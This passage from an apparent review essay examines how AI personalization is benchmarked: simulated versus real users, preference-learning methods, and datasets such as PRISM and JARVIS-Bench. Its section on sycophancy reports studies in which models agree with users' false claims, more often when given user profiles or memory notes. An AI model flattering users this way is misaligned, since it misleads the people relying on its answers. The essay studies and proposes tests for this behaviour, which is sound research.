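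Selectivity is the percentage of situations where an agent applies a preference that fits, minus the percentage where it applies one that doesn't. An agent that always applies the preference scores 0, and so does one that never applies it. When choosing among prepared replies, Claude Opus 5 applied the preference in 76.4% of situations where it fitted and 11.5% where it didn't, for a selectivity of 64.9 points. In written answers, the eight models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the items scored. Stricter instructions lowered this rate from 71.0% to 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra and raised the share of items where it handled both situations correctly from 17.9% to 26.8%.

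The scoring is debatable in places. When the coffee drinker could afford only the urn, Claude Opus 5 advised skipping it and visiting another shop later. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well agree with the advice. The scores also exclude answers that offer one option that follows the preference and one that doesn't, although some users would be happy to choose between them.

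On MemPABench, Li and colleagues found that storing notes in files helped assistants select the right preference and keep up with changes, but they still applied preferences in the wrong contexts.

### Agreeing with users when they are wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with users' views, even mistaken ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or doubt, so a model isn't penalized for confirming something true. Their test has 3,298 messages tailored to invented users, with labels showing, for example, whether a claim is false or disputed. An LLM judge uses the labels to decide whether a reply agrees inappropriately. The judge matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

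They first looked for a cause in three datasets of people's choices between replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often, but by small margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often, but not always, strongest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries.

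Automatic judges can also encourage agreement. When the researchers had a language model write a rubric for "supportiveness", the rubric penalized replies that "challenge the user's position". They trained a small model on rubrics for 20 such values and, separately, on rubrics for the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training on the original values and 36.9% after training on their opposites. The researchers had chosen values that were likely to increase agreement, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

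Personalization had the largest effect. Putting a short profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using someone else's profile made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 2.4 points. The profiles and messages were artificial, so these numbers don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

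Other evidence suggests that the effect varies with the model's role and with what it has stored about the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalization brings models closer to users emotionally, but that its effect on how independently the models judge depends on their role in the conversation. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on factual questions fell from 56.1% to 40.2% when the stored note pointed to a wrong answer.

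PAHF cannot detect this kind of sycophancy because it only scores whether the agent's action matches the user's preference. Its personas do hold beliefs that could be used to test for it, such as Alex's view that rest is the cure for fatigue. The agent should bring a drowsy Alex herbal tea, but if Alex asks whether caffeine makes people more alert, the agent should say yes. *PersistBench* (2026) targets questions of this type, where the user's beliefs should not influence the answer.

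A benchmark could penalize sycophancy by asking such questions with and without the agent's notes about the user and reporting any loss of accuracy. It would also need questions on which the user is right, since otherwise an agent could pass by always contradicting the user. To test for over-application, it could pair Alex's request for a drink with a request for a guest's drink. It should report these results separately from the success rate, because in a combined score an agent could make up for misleading Alex about caffeine by bringing the right tea.

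## Do artificial preferences represent real users?

PAHF's simulated user Alex believes that a drowsy person should avoid coffee, but few real people would agree. Nobody's taste in chatbot replies is exactly a weighted sum of ten reward models, either. How much this lack of realism matters depends on which of four questions a reader wants a benchmark to answer.

| Question | Example of a benchmark that fails |
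|---|---|
| Are the preferences as common as in real life? | Hardly any of its users like coffee |
| Do one user's preferences fit together as a person's do? | Its vegetarians love steakhouses |
| Do its users give feedback as people do? | Every user explains exactly what went wrong |
| Do methods that win with its users also win with real ones? | The top agent comes third with customers |

A benchmark can fail on one of these and pass on another. Liang and colleagues deliberately gave their household personas uncommon preferences, so the frequencies don't match those of real users. Their finding that an agent with outdated notes stops asking questions may well still hold for real users, because it doesn't depend on whether the user switched from herbal tea to coffee or the other way round. A benchmark could also match the national mix of tastes exactly and still favour methods that fail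 with customers, for instance because its simulated users explain every mistake, which real customers don't do.

### The case for inventing users

A benchmark designer knows the right answer for an invented user. Real people often contradict their own earlier judgments, so when one rejects a recommendation, the designer may not be able to tell whether the recommendation was bad or the person changed their mind.

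Inventing users also lets the designer control how much guessing helps. Spohn and colleagues could prove that an unpersonalized model gains nothing on their test only because they assigned preferences at random. A researcher could not repeat PAHF's third phase with 40 volunteers, because the volunteers would have to sincerely reverse their beliefs about fatigue. Some of the best controls for telling learning from guessing are therefore impossible with real people.

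Privacy is another reason to use artificial preferences, since anyone can publish an invented user's health problems and shopping habits. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, used real companies' design tests and could publish only aggregated results because the material was confidential. They acknowledge that this makes their work harder to reproduce.

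Invented users also cost less than real ones. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), an average maths-tutoring conversation with a chatbot cost $5.33 when the student was a person and $0.09 when it was the best simulated student. A developer who tries dozens of versions of an agent needs a fresh set of users for each one, starting in the same state every time. Zollo and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but consider it impractical, or even impossible, to use throughout the development of a method.

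These are good reasons to develop methods on invented users, but the evidence on whether the results apply to real users is less favourable.

### Matching a population

Zollo and colleagues compared PersonalLLM's simulated users with people, but on survey questions rather than chatbot replies. The simulated users answered questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of opinions on subjects from science to romance. A large and varied group of Americans had already answered the same questions. For each question, the researchers calculated the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the two sets of answers, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. The score is $1-W$, and the simulated users averaged 0.839 against the US population as a whole.

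For a question with two possible answers, $W$ is the difference in shares. If 70% of Americans and 60% of simulated users give the same answer, $W$ is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. But users who answered by tossing a coin would score 0.8 on that question, so 0.839 is less impressive than it sounds. It is higher than the score of every language model in the study that introduced the measure. However, across the 16 demographic groups in the main comparison, PersonalLLM's lead over ada, a small early OpenAI model, was only 0.005 to 0.034. The far more capable text-davinci-003 scored about 0.7. One explanation is that a wide spread of answers raises the score more than knowledge of people does.

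The score also measures how well a simulation matches the population, not each individual. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer tea while Carla and Dev prefer coffee. A simulation that reverses all four preferences would get a perfect score because half the people still prefer each drink, but it would be wrong about every person.

Less extreme cases have the same problem. If 60% of people prefer coffee and a simulation assigns coffee to a random 60% of them, the shares match. It is right about

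$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$$

of individuals, which is worse than assuming that everyone prefers coffee. PersonalLLM's users are not copies of particular people, so there is no individual to compare them with. A score of 0.839 can therefore support a claim about the mix of opinions in a crowd, but not a claim that an agent which satisfies one of these users would satisfy a person.

Other benchmarks have a language model write their personas, so the mix of preferences reflects the model's assumptions about people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested such assumptions on 20 datasets of human answers, ranging from moral dilemmas to ratings of jokes. Each of 45 models had to predict what share of a group chose each option. The score is essentially

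$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where $P$ is the people's answers, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ gives every option an equal share. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the shares. (To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers used the average of the lower term over each dataset.)

Suppose 80% of people choose the first of two options. Predicting equal shares would be off by 0.3. A model that predicts 62% would be off by 0.18, which is 40% less, so it would score 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 overall. Ten models scored below zero, so predicting equal shares would have been more accurate. Scores rose with model size and correlated closely with general knowledge, so current models, which are well over a year newer, would probably do better.

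One of the weaknesses may be less likely to disappear as models improve. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but made them worse on the questions that divided people most. Those are the questions for which personalization matters, and nearly all the models that simulate users have had this training. The models also predicted the answers of specific groups less accurately than those of whole populations. The loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 points for men and women, though Hu and colleagues had chosen questions on which groups differ a lot.

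A designer can at least state which population the personas stand for. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers published between 2023 and early 2025 that used personas, and found that 43% targeted an unspecified "general population". In 65%, the main text didn't discuss whether the personas were representative, so readers can't tell whether they were.

### Preferences that belong to one person

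A simulated population can have the right share of people giving each answer to every question and still include people with unrealistic combinations of preferences. Suppose half of a town is vegetarian and the other half likes steakhouses. A simulation that assigns the two traits independently gets both shares right, but a quarter of its residents are vegetarians who like steakhouses.

Invented users can have too few or too many connections between their preferences. PAHF's shopping tasks change a user's preferences by reshuffling each feature of each product separately, so the user's new taste in washing machines doesn't predict their taste in microwaves. A real shopper who dislikes touchscreens on washing machines would probably dislike them on microwaves too. An agent that infers this gains nothing in the benchmark and may lose points.

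When a language model fills in the connections, it tends to make them too strong. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's answers to 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The World Values Survey data covered 63 countries, and each question had about 100 respondents. For comparison, they built a lookup table that returned the most common answer among other people with similar demographics.

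On the US questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model matched it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and no model did better than 27.7%. But when the models gave a probability for each answer, the overall shares they predicted on the US questions were very close to the real ones. As in the tea-and-coffee example, the models described the group well but predicted individual answers no better than a simple table.

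The models also exaggerated how much a person's group determines their opinions. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers (correlations of roughly 0.12 and 0.82). On whether government should provide for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while one model's simulated respondents differed by 74. Better models didn't solve the problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

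Exaggeration of this kind would make a personalization benchmark reward stereotyping. If a model wrote the personas from demographic profiles, an agent that learned a user's politics could infer the user's opinion of banks, and the benchmark would count this as successful personalization. With real customers, the same inference would be little better than a guess. Benchmark designers can detect this problem by scoring stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences separately, as Jiang and colleagues did.

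Kuric and colleagues found no systematic benefit from more detailed personas. They used data from 29 tests in which 2,073 people chose between designs, such as two versions of an app screen, across 78 tasks. In the main simulation, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole audience and answered for 20 participants at a time. The design the model chose most often was also the people's favourite in 53% of tasks. The distribution of its choices differed significantly from the real one in 44% of tasks, and in 46% when the researchers removed the details about age, education, personality and experience.

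The simulation was much less accurate when the model answered for one person at a time. The distribution of choices differed from the real one in 91% of tasks, mainly because the simulated participants nearly all agreed. On average, only 1.8 designs per task received any votes, compared with 2.6 when the model answered for a group. This is more worrying than the group result because a personalization benchmark needs individuals who differ.

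All three of the study's researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which hosted the tests on its platform and has a commercial interest in research with real participants. They conclude that a newer model, GPT-5.2, brought no improvement, although it picked the people's favourite in 65% of tasks, up from 53%. With only 78 tasks, a real improvement of that size would be easy to miss.

All three of these studies of synthetic people have a more general limitation. The model had to work out what people would prefer, whereas PAHF's simulated users are given their preferences in their instructions and only have to act on them. The studies are therefore evidence against having a model invent realistic tastes from a profile, but much weaker evidence against having it play a user whose tastes somebody has already specified.

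### Feedback from simulated users

A simulated user with realistic tastes might still express them in an unrealistic way. Batzner and colleagues distinguish between representative personas, which match the relevant population, and ecologically valid experiments, whose conditions resemble real use. In 60% of the papers they reviewed, the interaction was entirely artificial. A common method was to put a sentence such as "Suppose there is a person who is politically liberal" into the model's instructions, but real users rarely introduce themselves like that. The review covered papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, many of which were not about personalization, so the share may differ among personalization benchmarks.

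Dou and colleagues directly measured the difference between simulated and real users. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid participants used a chatbot to help them work through a maths problem or write a document. The conversations covered nine chatbots, which participants rated from 1 to 10. The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, the model that simulates users in PAHF's main experiments. A separate rater, also GPT-4o, scored the chatbots in these simulated conversations.

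| | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message, people | 15.5 | 32.6 |
| Words per message, plain simulator | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| Words per message, simulator with profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Correlation with people's ratings, plain simulator | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with people's ratings, simulator with profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The plain simulator's messages were too polite and explained too much. When a student writes only a few words, the tutor has to find out what they have misunderstood, but a student who explains their reasoning in 90 words has already revealed much of this. An agent that learns well from students who explain themselves fully may learn little from those who don't.

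Profiles describing how a person wrote and interacted, such as how often they sought clarification, helped a great deal. For document writing, the profiles also covered what the person wanted from the document. The remaining gap is partly due to using GPT-4o as the rater. Even on real conversations, its ratings didn't fully match people's, with correlations of 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for the interaction in document writing.

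But the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. GPT-4o extracted a profile from what a participant had written, then played that participant. A designer who invents a user has no such conversation, so the results for the simulator without profiles may be a better guide to most invented users. The results with profiles show what is possible with real data about each person.

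Adding detail to the profiles also made the simulator follow each instruction about interaction style less reliably. It had trouble imitating some simple human habits, such as making grammatical mistakes and writing maths without formal notation. PAHF avoids one of these problems by telling its simulated users to answer briefly, but brevity alone doesn't make feedback realistic.

Kuric and colleagues also found that simulated participants explained their choices differently from people. The simulated participants often praised a general quality such as clarity, or a button that was identical in every design. People more often mentioned specific differences between the designs, their feelings, and things they wanted to avoid, such as sharing personal information. The simulated participants never said they disliked all the options. That reaction is valuable evidence for a shopping agent, but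 an agent tested on users who always find something to praise would get no practice in handling it.

### When two simulators agree

Liang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the model that played the users. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in that role and kept GPT-4o as the agent. The table shows the household scores from the test phases.

| Agent | Original preferences, GPT-4o as user | Original preferences, GPT-4.1 as user | Changed preferences, GPT-4o as user | Changed preferences, GPT-4.1 as user |
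|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 31.4% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 57.8% | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 66.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 73.5% | 68.8% | 68.3% |

The combined agent's score rose by three points before the change in preferences and fell by half a point after it. The choice of simulator can't affect the test scores of the agent with no memory, but they still fell by 0.9 points in one test and 2.1 in the other. A three-point rise is therefore only slightly larger than the differences that arise by chance. Upgrading the combined agent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 had a much larger effect, raising its score from 70.5% to 82.3%.

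In the shopping tasks, where the new model only answered questions before each purchase, the combined agent's scores fell by 2.0 and 2.4 points.

This is good evidence that the results don't depend on quirks in how GPT-4o phrases its answers, but it isn't evidence that people would produce the same results. Both simulators come from OpenAI and followed the same personas and instructions. Both answer the agent's questions, describe their preferences truthfully and object when the agent gets something wrong, so replacing one with the other can't show how the results would change with users who don't do these things.

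Suppose real users name the drink they wanted in only half of their complaints, and otherwise say "not that one". If two simulators always name the drink, an agent will get similar scores with either, and both scores will be too high. Adding more simulators that do the same wouldn't correct this, however closely the scores agreed.

A more informative check would be to change the users' behaviour. Researchers could make some users ignore a share of the agent's mistakes, reject a drink without saying why, or occasionally name the wrong one. If the four agents still ranked in the same order, the conclusions would be more likely to hold for real people.

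### The ImageNet analogy

Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users are faithful models of people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that drove much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s. They argue that telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task, but it was hard enough that methods which improved on it also improved real applications. Similarly, a method that adapts to PersonalLLM's artificial users might adapt to real people, even though nobody's tastes work like theirs.

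A test doesn't have to look like its application. Searching a database for users with similar tastes, or learning from a handful of choices, could be useful skills whatever the tastes are. An agent that can't do these things with perfectly consistent users is unlikely to do them with inconsistent ones.

But difficulty alone doesn't make a benchmark useful. Predicting the choices of users who pick at random would be very hard, and progress on it would help no one. ImageNet's categories may have been odd, but its pictures were real photographs and people had checked the labels, so a program that learned to recognize fur, ears and legs in them had learned something about the visible world. PersonalLLM's prompts and replies are realistic, but its preferences come from ten reward models combined in different proportions. A closer equivalent in computer vision would be a set of real photographs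 labeled by different mixtures of ten programs.

The difference between artificial and real users matters most for methods that learn from other users. PersonalLLM's users differ in only ten weights, so a method that estimates those weights well can predict all of a new user's preferences. Real users' tastes may not be describable with so few numbers. If they aren't, the method would lose its advantage, while a simpler one that stored individual likes and dislikes might still work.

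A benchmark with artificial users could rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose the artificial users' tastes in food always reveal their tastes in films, while among real people the two are unrelated. One agent asks about food and infers which of two films the user would prefer. It is right 100% of the time in the benchmark but only 50% of the time with real people. Another agent asks about films but records a fifth of the answers wrongly, so it is right 80% of the time with both groups. The benchmark would rank the first agent higher, even though the second would serve real people better.

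ImageNet is also a single case, and it became famous because it succeeded. It shows that an unrealistic benchmark can lead to real progress, but not that a particular one will. To find out, researchers have to test the same methods on real users and compare the rankings with the benchmark's.

### Would the same methods win?

Dou and colleagues made this kind of comparison for general chatbots. Their correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 measure how similarly people and simulated users ranked 27 combinations, each pairing a chatbot with a difficulty level or document type. The results are encouraging, especially since the plain simulator did noticeably worse, and they suggest that more realistic feedback leads to more realistic rankings.

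However, a correlation of this size can come largely from recognizing very weak systems. In document writing, participants gave similar ratings to all the chatbots except two small ones from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, which account for six of the 27 combinations. A simulator that put those six at the bottom, as people did, but ordered the other 21 at random would still have an expected rank correlation of about 0.52, close to the plain simulator's 0.55.

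Personalization methods often perform similarly. On PAHF's original household tasks, the combined agent beat the one that learned only from corrections by just 2.6 points, a difference that a simulator might easily get wrong. The combined agent's 38-point lead over the agent with no memory is much more likely to appear with real users too. Dou and colleagues also tested only single conversations, so their results don't show whether simulated users can replace people in tests of what an agent remembers between conversations.

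Averages over many conversations hide individual differences too. When two participants worked on the same topic with the same chatbot, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 42% of cases in the document task and 56% in tutoring. A personalization benchmark has to measure which users each chatbot suits, and a simulator could reproduce every chatbot's average rating without capturing this.

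Checking PAHF's household results directly with real people would not be very expensive. Suppose separate groups of 40 people worked with each of the four agents, and each person did 30 learning tasks and 30 test tasks. At a minute per task, paying all 160 people the $20 an hour that Dou and colleagues paid would cost $3,200. Someone would also have to build scenes around each person's tastes, and the study would have to leave out the reversal of preferences. If the agents ranked in the same order as in the benchmark, this would be fairly strong evidence that the benchmark's ranking holds for real users, because four agents can finish in 24 orders.

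Even this study would reliably detect only large differences between agents. With 1,200 test tasks per agent, the gap between two success rates near 70% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, or more if some people are easier to please than others. The study could therefore fail, by chance, to show the 2.6-point advantage of asking questions as well as learning from corrections.

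## What changes when the preferences come from real people?

A designer who replaces invented users with real people gives up known answers and repeatable tests, but gains tastes and habits that no designer or language model made up.

### Predicting people's answers from their daily lives

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, recruited 70 people to log their daily lives in a mobile app. Their benchmark, JARVIS-Bench, uses the records of 42 of them, who logged for 28 to 44 days. Participants recorded things such as meals, work, sleep, shopping and travel, and sometimes added a photograph or a note about their mood. Each person also filled in a short profile and took a 100-question survey about their preferences, with four options per question. In the main test, a model has to predict those answers.

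People log some parts of their lives much more thoroughly than others, so the researchers had GPT-5 mini write events to fill the gaps. About half of the roughly 440 events in each person's record are synthetic. GPT-5 mini first summarized the person's profile and survey answers, then used the summary to write events that show the person's preferences through behaviour, such as a late dinner or a change in the order of errands. Its input didn't include the survey questions when it wrote the events, and the real entries kept their original content.

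The test has five levels, each of which gives the model more information about the person.

| What the model receives | Mean accuracy of 54 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| The first 14 days of the log | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| The full log | 47.2% | 55.0% |
| The full log and the profile | 50.7% | 58.9% |
| The full log, the profile and a hint from the survey | 61.7% | 73.2% |

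The full log raised mean accuracy by 12.4 points, and the first two weeks accounted for 10.6 of them. The profile added only 3.5 points. GPT-6 Astra scored highest both with the full log alone and with the hint, although its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol was small enough to be chance.

Models scored 73.2% with a hint from the summary that GPT-5 mini wrote using the person's own survey answers. The hint is deliberately vague and names no question or option, so a model can't just copy the answers from it. But an agent that had only observed the person wouldn't have the hint, so 55.0% is a better guide to what current models can infer from behaviour.

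Even with no information about the participant, the models averaged almost ten points above the 25% expected from chance, presumably because some answers are more common than others. Always giving the other participants' most common answer might do better still. None of the five levels gives the model another participant's log, so the results don't show how much of the gain depends on having the right person's log.

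### How much of the evidence is real?

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tested four models on the real events alone.

| Model | No log | Real events only | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

Most of the log's benefit came from the synthetic events, which a language model wrote after being given a summary of the person's answers. Real events raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 3.4 points, and the synthetic events raised it by another 11.0, about three-quarters of the total gain. For Qwen3.6-27B, the share was 80%. The researchers conclude that the synthetic events strengthen the evidence around the real ones instead of creating it, but a good score on the full log may largely show that one language model can pick up clues that another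 one wrote into it.

The low scores on real events could mean that the logs contain little evidence about what the survey asked, or that the models miss that evidence. Having outsiders answer the survey from the same logs, as Yang and colleagues did with shopping records in APeB, would help to tell which. The JARVIS-Bench researchers decided against this because a stranger can't know someone's preferences better than that person does. That is true, but a stranger's score would still show how much the log reveals.

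They did check whether the results depended on which model wrote the synthetic events. Qwen3.6-Plus rewrote the events from scratch for 15 of the participants. Scores at the highest level moved by at most 4.7 points, and five models kept the same ranking. Like agreement between two simulated users, this rules out a quirk of one model but doesn't show that the events resemble what the participants would have done.

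The participants could judge that better. Each reviewed their assembled record, with a sample of the synthetic events picked out, and said whether it felt like a plausible stretch of their own life. If not, the researchers generated new events. The benchmark leaves out eight people who never confirmed their record. This check is useful, but an event can be plausible without being typical. Leaving out these eight may also make the benchmark easier, since they are probably the people language models portray worst.

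Another 14 people logged too little and six didn't finish the survey, so the study lost 40% of its participants. Those who remained were willing to record their lives for at least four weeks, which many people wouldn't do. About 75% of participants were in the United States, and 69% usually went to sleep in the middle of the night. The researchers limit their conclusions to this group.

### Would the participants give the same answers again?

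The answer key relies on each person's survey answers being stable. Zhang, Huang and colleagues do not report repeating the survey, and they put the attainable score at 100% because each person defines their own right answers. If people would change some of their answers on another day, the attainable score is lower.

The calculation for repeated judgments of chatbot replies also applies here. If people gave the same answer a hypothetical 80% of the time when asked again, and their mistakes were spread evenly across the other three options, about 89% of the recorded answers would match their settled preferences. A model that knew every settled preference would then score about 89%, and GPT-6 Astra's 73.2% would be 16 points below the maximum instead of 27. People repeated only 68.0% of their choices between chatbot replies in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but survey questions about daily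 habits may well produce steadier answers.

JARVIS-Bench also tests whether models can tell when someone wants help. Participants flagged such moments in their logs and explained what they needed. The test uses 254 logged events from 15 people, who wanted help in 111 of them. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right (precision) with the share of real needs it finds (recall). A program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 111/254, or 0.437, and a recall of 1, so its score would be

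$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.437 \times 1}{0.437 + 1} = 60.8\%$$

When ten models read the events as text, the best scored 70.5%, and four scored below 60.8%. Across the full logs, people flagged only about 5% of their entries, so an assistant that always offered help would soon annoy them. The models were also poor at working out why people wanted help. The best gave a reason that matched the participant's own about 40% of the time.

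Both tests measure inference from behaviour. The model reads a finished log and nobody responds to its predictions, so JARVIS-Bench doesn't show whether an agent can learn from corrections.

### Learning from a person's own choices

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) had real people teach a system by choosing between replies. Their method, PReF, treats each person's taste as a weighted sum, as PersonalLLM does for its invented users, but it learns from many users' choices which qualities of a reply to add up. For a new person, it only has to estimate the weights. After the first comparison, it asks the person about pairs of replies for which its estimate is least certain. In tests with simulated users, PReF learned as much from 15 comparisons chosen this way as from more than 40 random ones.

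The qualities came from 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as wanting concise and formal replies. The researchers then recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two replies to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned from the first 15 choices. In the last 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default reply and a version of it revised to suit them, without knowing that the purpose of the comparisons had changed. The personalized reply won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

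This is good evidence that a system can learn something useful from 15 choices, even when it learned what to look for from simulated users. The benefit was smaller than in simulation, where PReF won 83% of comparisons after ten choices and 85% after 20. The simulated users cared only about traits that PReF had already learned to measure, while a real volunteer might care about something else. The individual results fit this explanation, since some volunteers preferred the personalized reply almost every time and others were close to indifferent.

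The study doesn't show how much of the 67% win rate came from personalization, because it compared the revised replies only with GPT-4o's default replies. If most scientists at these universities prefer, say, more concise replies than GPT-4o normally gives, revising everyone's replies in the same way would also have won more than half the time. Giving each volunteer some replies revised for a different volunteer would show how much the individual weights added.

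In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of app screens, which a language model had designed on request. Any two people chose the same screen 62.4% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 72% for forms and 54% to 57% for screens such as media players and login pages.

Thirteen of the participants then explained their choices on the 106 most divisive pairs. They often mentioned the same features but had different preferences about them, such as whether a theme should be light or dark. They also differed in which features mattered to them. Two participants both liked screens with plenty of images, but one more often gave readability as a reason and the other visual polish. These differences were fairly stable. When the researchers split the material in half at random,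 people's emphasis on readability over polish in one half correlated at 0.92 with their emphasis in the other. The correlation for light or dark themes was 0.53, and typically only seven people had enough data to include.

Participants could revise their earlier choices while explaining them, and they kept 92.7%. This is much higher than the 68.0% consistency for chatbot replies, possibly because participants could see their earlier choices and were less willing to change a choice they had to justify.

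Peng and colleagues predict a new person's choices by treating that person as a mixture of earlier participants. Every earlier participant starts with the same weight. After each choice by the new person, Bayes' rule gives more weight to those who would probably have made the same one. The researchers tested this by treating each of the 20 participants in turn as the new person. The method correctly predicted 61.12% of the new person's choices before using any data about them and 62.05% after eight choices, so nearly all of its accuracy came from what the other 19 people liked.

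In a live test with 12 new people, the method used eight choices from each person to pick screens that a model had designed for them. These screens won 60.35% of their comparisons. Screens picked by a language model that had read the person's written description of their tastes won 50.9%, and screens designed without any information about the person won 41.25%. But the method also used thousands of earlier judgments, which the alternatives didn't have. The live test didn't include a version that used those judgments without the new person's eight choices, and in the offline test that version was almost as accurate as the full method. The method may therefore have won more because it started with a better estimate of what people generally like than because it learned about the individual.

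### Assistants that people use for real work

In these studies, people compare options that researchers give them. *Deep Personalization* (2026) tested Coco, a desktop assistant that ten people used for a week during their normal work. Coco watches the screen and offers help without being asked, so it has to learn when its suggestions are welcome. Its average estimated F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week.

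The preferences Coco learned are more informative than its score. By the second day, it had learned from feedback that a visible "TODO" often meant a chance to help. On the fifth day, it learned to help while the user was filling in a "TODO" but to stay quiet while they were scrolling through the document. This preference depends on context, like Alex's taste in drinks, but no designer had written it down. However, a week is short, and some of the improvement could come from people getting used to the assistant and finding more uses for it. A comparison with an assistant that never updates would separate this effect from Coco's learning.

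Testing personalization on people's own tasks also shows where it doesn't help. In a study for *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), five computer science students used a tool that writes research reports and tailors them to papers the user supplies. All five preferred the tailored reports on their own questions. But when the tool suggested ways to tailor a report, they liked personalized suggestions about as often as generic ones, roughly 60% of the time.

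### Replaying recorded choices

Recording people's choices once and reusing them is cheaper than running live studies. PRISM, a major source of such records, contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants born in 75 countries and asked them to discuss topics of their own choosing, including controversial ones. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a sliding scale. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies at each later turn.

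PRISM shows that people want different things from chatbots. A participant from the representative US sample who saw the most popular model's reply next to those of three other models had only a 45% chance of rating it highest. People also disagreed when they had asked nearly the same question, so differences in topic can't fully explain the disagreement.

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, turned these records into a test of learning from feedback. They replayed, in order, the conversations of 50 PRISM participants who each had more than 20 turns. At each turn, the system predicts which reply the person chose, then is given the real choice and updates its estimate of their preferences. HyperTrace, their own system, keeps five hypotheses about the person in ordinary language, such as that they want concise practical details, and weights each by how well it has predicted the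 person's choices so far.

After 20 turns, HyperTrace predicted 61.4% of choices, 22.1 points more than at the first turn. Part of that gain probably has nothing to do with learning. A PRISM conversation opens with up to four replies and continues with two, so a random guess is right 25% of the time at the first turn and 50% at most later ones. These participants averaged about four turns per conversation. If the test kept the original sets of replies, random guessing over a whole conversation would be right

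$$\frac{0.25 + 3 \times 0.5}{4} \approx 44\%$$

of the time, 19 points more than at the first turn. This would explain why all six systems in the comparison improved on PRISM, by between 4 and 22 points.

Comparing systems over the same turns avoids the problem. HyperTrace's 61.4% was 7 points ahead of a system that keeps a running list of notes, and almost 15 ahead of one that looks up similar past turns. Shen and colleagues ran the same test on 50 invented users from PersonaMem-v2. HyperTrace reached 37.7% with these users and gained 15.5 points, while the other five systems changed by between −8.5 and +2.5. The top three systems finished in the same order with real and invented users. The main difference was that one system fell from fourth place to last. This is weak evidence because it covers only six systems, but it is one of the few direct comparisons of whether the same methods do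 best with both kinds of user.

The replay also shows that real people reveal little about their preferences. HyperTrace skipped the 49% of PRISM turns that it classified as containing no evidence of a preference. Many were greetings, or cases where one reply was simply better than the other. Hiding 80% of the choices from a cheaper version of HyperTrace lowered its accuracy only from 58.8% to 55.7%. It may have learned efficiently from the few choices it saw, or the hidden ones may have added little information.

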